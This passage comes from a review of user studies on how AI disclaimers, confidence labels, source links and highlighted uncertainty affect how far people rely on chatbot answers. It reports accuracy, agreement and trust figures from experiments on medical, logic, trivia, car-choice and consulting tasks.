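A larger problem is that the researchers deliberately gave each case signs of both diagnoses, so switching between them was neither right nor wrong. The trial therefore measured how much advice students took, but not whether they took the right advice. A warning could improve their judgement without changing that amount.

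In the logic experiment, people given plain advice followed 66% of the helpful advice and 56% of the harmful advice, an average of 61%. With the warning, the figures were 71% and 44%, an average of 57.5%. A study that recorded only the average would have found almost no effect, even though the appropriate reliance ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62. The trial's result is therefore compatible with the improvement that Bo and colleagues found, but doesn't support it.

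The warning may have prompted some thought. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those shown the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those not shown it (p = .059).

### A disclaimer inside a tutor's replies

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning in a Canadian university course on databases, where 199 students completed an assignment for bonus marks. They answered the first question alone, then revised their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For about half the students, the researchers had instructed the tutor to end each reply with a reminder to check it. The tutor wrote the reminder anew each time, so the wording could vary.

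The question had several correct options, and the tutor handled it badly, which the researchers had not planned. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after using it, while their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 marks and the others lost 0.14, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The disclaimer group also changed slightly fewer of their choices, but this could easily be chance (p = .19).

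Even a real effect on marks would not show that the students became better at judging the tutor's advice. The tutor's help tended to make answers worse, so students who ignored it would usually have done better, and a disclaimer that made them distrust every reply would have produced the same effect. To distinguish better judgment from general distrust, the researchers would have needed a second question on which the tutor was usually right.

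The chat logs are more encouraging. Students shown the disclaimer wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words compared with 22 for those without it (p = .03), perhaps because they explained their problem more fully. In the written feedback, no student mentioned the disclaimer, but several asked for features that would make checking easier, such as citations or references to the course material. Some wanted the tutor or its developers to be responsible for its mistakes.

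### Wording, placement, task and sample size

The three experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one feature, but the wording of the disclaimers may have mattered. Kıyak and colleagues used a notice that many students had probably seen before. Bo and colleagues used a less familiar sentence that gave a reason for caution, which was that the model might not know the user's situation.

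Many people already know what the standard notice says. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. About 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Respondents disliked statements such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred advice to double-check or verify the results. Some wanted to know how.

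Kelley and colleagues, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, recommend clear advice on checking answers instead of vague, repeated warnings. But they measured which phrases people liked, not which ones led people to find errors. Respondents also liked being told that AI is "constantly improving", a message that could well make them less careful. Google, which sells AI products, has an interest in notices that do not put customers off.

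A longer and more specific warning can lower trust. Zhou and colleagues showed 500 US adults five conversations in which ChatGPT answered health questions. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes". The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the line alone and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

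The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a language model. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 with the line alone, a difference that could be chance. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people could tell good answers from bad, so the loss of trust may have been helpful or harmful. They also did not include a group without any warning, so they could not measure the effect of the short line by itself.

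Describing where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising than warning in general that it can fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions improved error detection and appropriate reliance across three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, the descriptions gave people a reason to treat some answers differently from others.

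Placement may matter too. In the logic experiment and the database class, the warning was part of the reply, so anyone who read to the end would see it. A warning elsewhere on the screen is easier to overlook. But Kıyak and colleagues displayed theirs prominently, so poor visibility is unlikely to explain their result.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short paragraphs of advice with no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Placement did not significantly change how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so the ratings are a poor measure of what a disclaimer does. Some participants took the warning as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence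 in the information.

The task also affects how much a warning can achieve. A closer look can reveal a flaw in a logical argument, but it cannot settle a diagnosis that the researchers have made ambiguous. The medical students also had more reason to stand by their first answer, because they had years of relevant training, while Bo and colleagues chose logic questions that needed no specialist knowledge but were hard for most people.

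Finally, none of the experiments was large enough to be conclusive. In the logic experiment, about 100 people saw each version of the advice, and each person answered only two questions. Excluding answers that already matched the advice left roughly 170 decisions per version, split between helpful and harmful advice. A modest true effect could easily appear in one experiment of this size and not in another.

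### What happens when the warning keeps appearing

People tend to ignore a notice that keeps appearing when nothing is wrong, an effect known as habituation. Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms develop a related problem, alarm fatigue. If a model gets 3% of its answers wrong and every answer carries the same warning, 97 out of every 100 warnings appear on correct answers.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure habituation. Half the participants in the logic experiment finished within 9 minutes and 44 seconds, the medical students saw three replies, and the database students worked on a single assignment. Bo and colleagues doubt that the benefit they found would last, and suggest that a fixed warning may work best for new users or for tools that people use occasionally. If the medical students had already learned to ignore the ChatGPT notice, that could help explain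 why it had no measurable effect on them.

Research on app notifications gives a rough idea of how quickly attention can fade. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) reports that the share of people who click on notifications written from a fixed template typically falls by 15–25% over 30 days. In one system, engagement after four weeks was 18% higher with messages newly written by a language model than with fixed templates. Clicking on a notification is very different from heeding a warning, but this suggests that a disclaimer might hold people's attention longer if its wording varied. Bo and colleagues also propose varying the wording, as well as showing the warning only when errors are especially likely, but they have tested neither idea over time.

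People can also become less careful for good reasons. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, distinguishes two reasons that participants became less vigilant. Some had learned more about the threats and could protect themselves more precisely. Others understood the danger no better than before and relaxed only because nothing bad had visibly happened. The participants were not responding to repeated warnings on a screen, but the distinction also applies to chatbots.

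Someone who checks 50 answers and finds them all correct has a reason to check less often, but a person who checks none may feel just as reassured, because an undetected error looks the same as a correct answer. One respondent in the survey by Kelley and colleagues checked results at first but came to trust them more after using AI for a long time. Whether that trust was justified depends on what the early checks found, and a disclaimer that never changes gives no information about that.

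## Confidence labels and sources attached to each answer

A confidence label or a list of sources differs from one answer to the next, unlike a fixed warning, so it might help a reader decide which answers to check.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, describe source links as a common design pattern in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Confidence scores have been slower to appear. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, noted that users do not usually see a model's internal confidence and have to guess it from the wording of the answer. Warren and colleagues still considered it unclear how designers should present such scores.

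### What people take "confidence" to mean

In March 2025 Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a conversation about a drug's side effects, in which one reply had a high-confidence mark and the next a low one. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the mark meant. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already done the checking, and said, "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

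Readers can interpret a confidence label in different ways, and they act differently as a result. Suppose a 20-sentence answer about a drug is labelled "85% confident". A reader who takes this as the probability that the answer is right sees a 15% risk of error and may look up the dose. A reader who takes it as the share of the answer that is accurate expects about three sentences to be wrong and has to find them. A reader who thinks the system has verified the answer sees no reason to check it, so the label discourages the checking it was meant to prompt. The scores that software can compute fit only the first interpretation, and only when they are well calibrated.

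Most of the eight people preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact. One said that for a health question they would want 100%, which a well-calibrated system could almost never display. The same person would forgive a low confidence rating on a right answer, but a high rating on a wrong one would make them "very mad", and they would probably stop using AI.

In May 2025, the same researchers surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly and also found demand for such marks. Some 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 59% said so for everyday matters such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked the information up online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Only 14 of the 1,000 said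 they always checked, while 95% were at least somewhat confident they could judge an answer's accuracy.

### One screenshot each for 5,151 people

The experiment that followed gives reason to doubt that confidence. In June 2025 Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults, all regular users of AI, a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers were daily watering for the plant, 8 metres per second squared instead of 2 for the block, and five times the usual starting dose for labetalol.

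Each participant saw one of six designs:

- no indicator
- a small "high" or "low" confidence label under the answer
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- a confidence percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

The researchers put high and low marks on both right and wrong answers, so the marks did not indicate whether an answer was right. Participants had to study the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating it.

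People who saw some kind of confidence mark rated answers with a high mark 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and answers with a low mark 3.62. The mark's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Because this compares high marks with low ones, it does not show that either is better than no mark.

Participants were hardly better at spotting errors by reading the answers. Right answers scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, about the same gap as between high and low marks. If the two effects add up, a wrong answer with a high mark would score about 3.69 and a right answer with a low mark about 3.70, so misplaced marks would cancel out what participants noticed for themselves. If every mark were correct, the gap between right and wrong answers would roughly double to 0.3 points, which is still small on a five-point scale.

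The choice of design mattered even less. Source icons scored 3.79 for perceived accuracy and percentages 3.66, a difference that could be chance (p = .07). People trusted answers with a simple label or source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage, but no design differed significantly from a plain answer in trust. The interviewees had mostly preferred percentages, which may have done worse because "85%" makes a 15% chance of error explicit and "high" does not. Participants saw only screenshots and could not open the sources, so any good impression the icons made came from their presence alone.

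People rated the medical answer lower than the other two for both accuracy and trust, whatever its confidence mark. Warren and colleagues suggest that the marks also have less effect on medical topics, but in their test for perceived accuracy, the mark's effect did not differ significantly between topics. Each topic had only one question, and both versions of the medical answer ended by telling the user to consult a healthcare professional. That advice alone could have made people cautious.

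After the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed between designs. It rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. People who had seen a high mark lost more trust overall than those who had seen a low mark, perhaps partly because they started from a higher level. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious marks may be preferable, since a confident error does more damage than an unnecessary doubt. But cautious marking also gives low marks to more right answers. In ordinary use nobody reveals the right answer, so people usually act on their first impression.

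These numbers are all ratings of a still image. Participants made no decision and had nothing to lose by ignoring the mark. Warren and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the small effects. Each person also saw only one mark, so nobody could compare a high one with a low one. ChatGPT's answers have changed in appearance since then, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*. Four of the six authors list Meta, which has its own chatbot, as an affiliation, and two of them state that they did the work while at the company.

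### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The marks in the screenshots were unrelated to correctness. Steyvers and colleagues instead studied answers worded to match the model's own confidence. They asked 301 people in the United States to each estimate, for 40 questions, the probability that a model's answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

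People who read the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of question, so they contained useful information about reliability that readers could not get from the text.

For 179 participants, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of each answer, regardless of their internal confidence. People's estimates followed the wording closely for all three models. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a confidence statement.

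Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the estimates for which the wording happened to fit, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Nobody used such a system directly. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and they separated right from wrong answers better for all three models. This is to be expected if people give higher estimates to "sure" than to "not sure" and the model is right more often when its confidence is high, because their estimates then partly follow the model's own ranking of its answers. They also reflect its misplaced confidence, since a model that is confidently wrong would write "sure".

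However, participants' own answers did not become more accurate. After giving their estimate on an exam question, they had to choose an option, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose something else, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. They could recognise that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one, and the task gave them only their own knowledge and the model's reply. A confidence mark is most useful to someone who can act on the doubt, for example by searching for another source or asking an expert.

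The wording had a much clearer effect here than the marks in the screenshots did. Each person saw many answers with different degrees of confidence, so the contrast was easy to notice, and the researchers asked for a probability for each one. Regular chatbot users also see many answers, but nobody asks them to rate each one.

The mix of questions was also unusual. The researchers chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A better model would be confident about most everyday questions, so its wording would seldom change. Regular users might also learn how far to trust the wording. These participants could not, because the wording was usually unrelated to the model's confidence.

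### "I'm not sure, but..." when people can search

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Participants could use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which they could check elsewhere if they had doubts. The replies were lightly edited answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong.

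One group saw plain replies. In the other two, a randomly chosen half of the replies opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The percentages below are estimates from the study's statistical models.

| | Plain replies | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
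| Final answer agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People who saw first-person doubt ("I'm not sure") agreed with the AI significantly less often than those who saw plain replies, and gave significantly more correct answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two doubt groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so first-person wording may not work better than impersonal wording.

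Participants were less willing to use the system when it expressed doubt in the first person. When the researchers asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid the wording that gave the best results for accuracy, since it also made people least willing to use the product.

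Kim and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI was right. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that they had not planned it in advance, so the figures are less certain. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct:

| | AI right, no doubt expressed | AI right, doubt expressed | AI wrong, no doubt expressed | AI wrong, doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person wording | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
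| Impersonal wording | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Expressing doubt helped people reject wrong answers, but it also led them to reject some right ones. First-person wording gains 8.4 correct decisions for every 100 wrong answers it appears on and loses 3.0 for every 100 right ones, so it helps overall if more than about 26% of the answers that carry it are wrong. Impersonal wording gains 15.2 and loses 11.7, so it helps if more than about 43% are wrong. The example detector described earlier meets both conditions for a model that is wrong 20% of the time, because 67% of the answers it flags are wrong. For a model that is wrong 3% of the time, only 20% of the flagged answers are wrong, and either wording would do more harm than good.

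That calculation covers only the answers that express doubt, but the doubt may also have affected how people judged the other answers. When a reply was wrong but expressed no doubt, the first-person group was correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the group that saw only plain replies. When a reply was right, the first-person group did no worse than the plain group, which was correct 88.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models, but the pattern looks more like better judgement than general distrust.

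Doubts placed at random probably improved judgement because they led people to verify the answers. In the first-person group, participants said they had relied on their own internet search for 34% of the replies that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Searching can expose a wrong answer and confirm a right one, so a warning can help even if it appears on both. In the exam-question experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, where participants could check replies only against their own knowledge, more accurately placed doubts did not lead to better answers.

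Even so, people with no AI did far better on the questions that the AI got wrong, answering 64.7% correctly. Nearly all of them searched, compared with about a fifth of those who saw plain replies. They were also more accurate overall, but the researchers had arranged for the AI to be wrong half the time, and this advantage would shrink or reverse with a more accurate system.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

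If checking helps, source links should help by making it easier. Three of the same researchers later tested this with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Participants answered eight trivia questions with two options each, reading a reply from an invented model called Theta before each answer. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither. The researchers let participants open the links but asked them not to search the internet themselves.

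The first two rows of the table are measured results. The other two show how many final answers would be correct if Theta were right half or nine-tenths of the time and people behaved the same way.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
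| Correct if Theta is right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Correct if Theta is right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = .002). Few other designs have improved appropriate reliance in this way.

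The best design depends on how accurate the model is. Showing sources without an explanation protected people best from wrong answers, but with a model that is right 90% of the time, people would do better with both. They would do better still by accepting every answer, since they would then be right 90% of the time. In every version, participants rejected at least a fifth of the right answers. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer often looked more plausible, which is also why people who saw only an answer agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones.

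Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, although four of their eight questions came with sources. On questions that Theta got wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they opened a link, 24.2% when they ignored the links, and 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful participants opened the links. Even after opening a source, people still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time. They also took about twice as long to answer when they clicked, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08.

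People may check sources more often when someone is watching. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people over video as they answered questions with ChatGPT and talked through their thinking. These participants opened sources in 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the online experiment. People might also check more if it took less effort. Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they might skip the links when in a hurry, and preferred designs that showed the relevant source passage next to the claim. Neither team tested whether such a design leads to better decisions.

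Links also made people more confident, whether or not they opened the links. Sources raised participants' confidence in their final answer for replies without an explanation, from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and one called their absence a "red flag".

The explanations sometimes contained evidence against the answer. One question asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The wrong version of Theta's answer was yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People could have noticed the contradictions by reading carefully, without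 an outside source, but they still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in some other way. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect such contradictions and highlight them.

The benefit of sources also depends on their quality. Kim and colleagues used links that were all real, relevant and mostly accurate, but they cite research in which popular AI search tools often made statements their sources did not support. Other chatbots have invented sources. A reader who opens such a link may discover the problem, but one who treats the links as evidence without opening them could trust a wrong answer more than if it had no sources.

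## Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A single confidence label on a long answer doesn't show which part is in doubt. An interface can instead mark individual words, sentences or steps of reasoning, usually with a coloured background. Villavicencio and colleagues call the size of the marked unit its granularity. Finer marks should make verification quicker, because looking up one number takes less time than checking a whole page, but experiments on whether people benefit have had mixed results. In an experiment on choosing cars, marks doubled the share of people who decided correctly when the model was wrong, but in one on medical questions, no kind of mark improved accuracy.

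### Red numbers in a search for cars

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first measured how often people miss a model's mistake when nothing marks it. They asked 90 people in the United States to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better SUV had more cargo space relative to its length, so every choice had a right answer. Some people used an ordinary search engine built on Bing, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in prose without links.

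The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 often got its cargo space wrong, giving the figure with the rear seats up when the task called for the figure with the seats folded down.

On the first four pairs, people with the model were right 95.3% of the time and people with the search engine 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the tasks, the model cut the time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the last pair, 47% of people with the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of people with the search engine.

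All 51 people who used the model followed its reply about the last pair of cars, which led 27 to choose the wrong car and 24 the right one. Most of the 27 had asked only one question, often by pasting in the wording of the task. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all got accurate replies. Nobody who got a wrong reply went back to check a particular car or measurement, and the model group rated its results as no less reliable than the search-engine group rated its own.

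For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 120 people and gave them all the older GPT-3, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5. The tool coloured only the measurements in a reply, red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less and green if the probability was higher. One group saw both colours, another saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text.

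The researchers arranged for the red marks to fall on mistakes. They gave the model the true measurements for every question except the first one each participant asked about the third and last pair. Replies about the first two pairs were therefore mostly correct and high-confidence, while the first reply about the third pair was often wrong and low-confidence.

On the third pair, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks (p = .02) and 58% of those who saw both colours (p < .01). Accuracy on the first two pairs was high in all three groups. People did not rate the marked versions as significantly less reliable or less pleasant to use.

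The marks worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, only 2 of 19 with plain text asked a meaningful follow-up. With marks, 5 of 24 did so on the second pair, where the numbers were mostly right, and 15 of 31 on the third. People with marks also took longer over the third pair, asking an average of 3.0 questions with red marks and 3.6 with both colours, compared with 2.2 with plain text.

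A good reliability indicator should produce this pattern, in which people do their extra checking mostly on the wrong answers. Even so, more than 40% of the people who had marks chose the wrong car, and about half of those who began with a direct comparison did not follow it up.

The set-up also made asking a second question unusually useful, because the tool had the true measurements by then. An ordinary model might repeat the same wrong number. The researchers did not set out to test a confident mistake, which the tool would have coloured green.

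### Medical questions with doubt shown by answer, step or word

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 US adults eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. None of the participants worked in medicine, and nearly all had a university degree. For each question they saw an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, and half of the answers were wrong. They could open the links in the answer or use a Google search panel on the same screen. Each of four groups had 48 people:

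- The plain group saw no sign of uncertainty.
- The whole-answer group saw a bar showing how uncertain the model said it was, as a percentage.
- The step group saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score.
- The word group saw red shading behind the text, darker for less probable words, with a slider to hide the fainter marks.

The first three rows of the table are estimates from the study's statistical models. The last row applies the first two estimates to a language model that is right nine times out of ten.

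| | Plain | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer was correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Correct if the model is right 90% of the time | 79.3% | 73.4% | 78.6% | 84.0% |

People who saw word marks agreed with the model 73.0% of the time overall, compared with 67.4% in the plain group, a significant increase. Agreement rose by 5.9 points on right answers and 5.6 points on wrong ones, and the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether the model was right. The red shading therefore seems to have made people more likely to accept answers in general. With a more accurate model, this would have led to more correct decisions, as the last row shows, but only because people would have accepted more answers, both right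 and wrong.

Oddly, marks of doubt made people more inclined to agree. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on individual words offer local reassurance. Perhaps a reader who sees a few red words in a long paragraph concludes that the model's confidence in the rest is high, but the experiment did not test this.

People who saw the step diagram clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the plain group, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Agreement did not rise. The researchers think that people treated the diagram itself as the check. One participant said, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

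The drop in searching was partly selective. People with the diagram searched for 33.9% of the questions that the model got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, so they mostly skipped searches they did not need. The plain group showed no such difference. Yet people with the diagram accepted wrong answers as often as the plain group did. The size of the drop for links is uncertain, because the paper's separate rates for right and wrong answers, 11.8% and 20.4%, are both far below the overall rate of 31.8%.

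The whole-answer bar also lowered people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09, and the step diagram lowered it to 3.96. Their answers were no more accurate with either one.

### Marked errors and omissions at a consulting firm

Both of these experiments used short questions with one right answer. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (Gosline, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested marks on a real office task. The team, from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, gave research staff at the firm 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that there were 140 participants. The staff received text from ChatGPT, could use as much of it as they liked, and could consult any source.

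Orange marks covered statements that might be untrue, and purple marks covered text that matched the prompt and other sources. Below the text, a blue list gave the points that the prompt required but ChatGPT had left out. One group saw all three colours, another saw only the orange and blue, and a third saw no marks.

Compared with people who saw marks, people without them missed 31% more errors on the first summary and 10% more on the second. The difference was larger for omissions. People noticed 17% of them without marks, 48% with all three colours and 54% with orange and blue.

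The blue list covers omissions, which marks inside a text cannot show. The software has to compare the text with the prompt, so the list works only for points that the user asked for and would not help someone who did not know what to ask.

The researchers also planted errors that they deliberately left unmarked. Results for these errors could have shown whether marks made people less careful with the rest of the text, but the article in MIT Sloan Management Review does not report them separately or specify whether its totals count marked errors, unmarked errors or both. Even if people missed fewer errors overall, they may have caught more of the marked errors and fewer of the unmarked ones.

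People who saw all three colours took 43% longer on the first summary and 61% longer on the second than people without marks. With only orange and blue, the difference in time was not significant. The purple marks on text that seemed correct therefore appear to have slowed people down a lot, and people who saw them did not notice more omissions.

The staff and the task make these results more realistic than most, but the highlights were probably better than a real product could offer, because the tool was hypothetical and people helped place them. Accenture also has an interest in the outcome, and several of the researchers work there, including Chakraborty, its chief responsible AI officer.

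In every group, the finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text. Participants with marks caught more of the errors than those without, but both were about equally likely to say that they had become more aware of the errors to look for.

### Whether the marks fall on real errors

In the car experiment, the red marks mostly fell on wrong numbers. In the medical experiment, they fell wherever GPT-4o-mini was unsure. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers on which this uncertainty was informative, and some participants noticed that the model's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers".

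The choice of words to mark may matter as much as the model. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only measurements, where a low probability usually means that the model also gave some probability to other, conflicting numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues shaded every improbable word, so some of their marks probably reflected doubt about phrasing rather than facts. The same is probably true of the marks that Bo and colleagues tested on logic questions, which did not significantly improve appropriate reliance.

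*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to mark. Thirty programmers corrected errors in short programs that a model had written. Highlighting the least probable code gave no benefit over unhighlighted code on a variety of measures. In one program, a highlight fell on a function name, which the model could have chosen from many options, while the actual mistake was a "1" that should have been "−1".

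The other highlights marked the code that programmers were most likely to change. With these, people finished faster and made more of their edits in the places that needed them. But the researchers knew what programmers would change because they had first asked nine other programmers to correct the same programs. A product would have to predict the changes for code that nobody had corrected yet.

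Accurate marks also helped in a recent experiment on written answers. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions about the internal documents of fictional companies. Each person saw a model's answer, which might contain up to two planted errors, and could open the documents with a click. GPT-5 compared the answer with the documents and flagged doubtful sentences. It flagged all 104 false or unsupported sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, so about 85% of its marks were right.

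People answered 78.1% of the quiz questions correctly without marks and 84.4% with marks in one colour. They answered 87.5% correctly when sentences that contradicted the documents had a different colour from sentences the documents did not support, though the extra gain could be chance. GPT-5 had also written the answers, so its success rate may not carry over to errors by other models.

Kamei and colleagues then gave the same people 20 more answers and swapped the labels on half of them, making those marks wrong. Quiz accuracy was 78.6% with the wrong marks and 90.0% with the right ones (p = .04). With the wrong marks, people did about as well as they had with no marks. This comparison is rough, because the two sets used different questions and everyone saw the additional answers last, when they may have been tired.

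Checking software often does worse on real material. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 flags on answers about European heart-disease guidelines. Only 284 (47%) marked real hallucinations. Another 235 were mistakes by the checking software, and the rest involved differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. The real hallucinations were often subtle, and about two-thirds concerned a numerical threshold or the strength or logic of a recommendation. Marks would be valuable here because a reader could easily miss a slightly wrong threshold without them, but more than half would point to something other than a hallucination.

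### How easy it is to check a marked passage

Even when a mark is accurate, the reader still has to find out what is true. In the car experiment, that took asking the same tool one more question. In the experiment by Kamei and colleagues, the source documents contained the answer to every quiz question.

The medical questions were much harder. One participant said they had checked carefully on the web and felt very confident, but they answered only half of the questions correctly, the average score expected from guessing. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that on hard subjects, users who are shown uncertainty must also get help understanding the material.

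Help with checking an answer can make people check less if it comes from a model. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for people who had to judge whether a model's answers about a document were right. Some people had only the full document, while others also had passages picked out by a search program or an explanation written by a language model. Both aids saved time, but people with the model's explanations relied more on the answers and were worse at detecting wrong ones. The retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, but the full document may allow higher accuracy for complicated ones.

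Kamei and colleagues also tested adding a short note explaining why GPT-5 had flagged each sentence. Quiz accuracy was 86.9% with the notes and 87.5% without them. People opened the source documents 9.1 times per 20 answers with the notes and 12.3 times with colours alone. The evidence for this difference is weak, but it may mean that some people read the note instead of the source. They still ranked the version with notes as the most useful.

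### How many marks a reader can use

The more marks an answer has, the less attention each one gets. Some participants in the medical experiment used the red words as an "attention guide", while others found them distracting and called them "visual noise". Participants could hide weaker marks with the slider, but they had to decide for themselves how much doubt was worth seeing.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could make that decision for the reader. They asked 18 people aged 18 to 26 to review long AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate, and allowed them only five checks per text. In one version, every sentence carried a label of low, medium or high support. In the other, called U-Lens, the software picked out the most doubtful passages, ranked them by priority and suggested how to check each one.

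| Average per text | Label on every sentence | Prioritised list |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on passages without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
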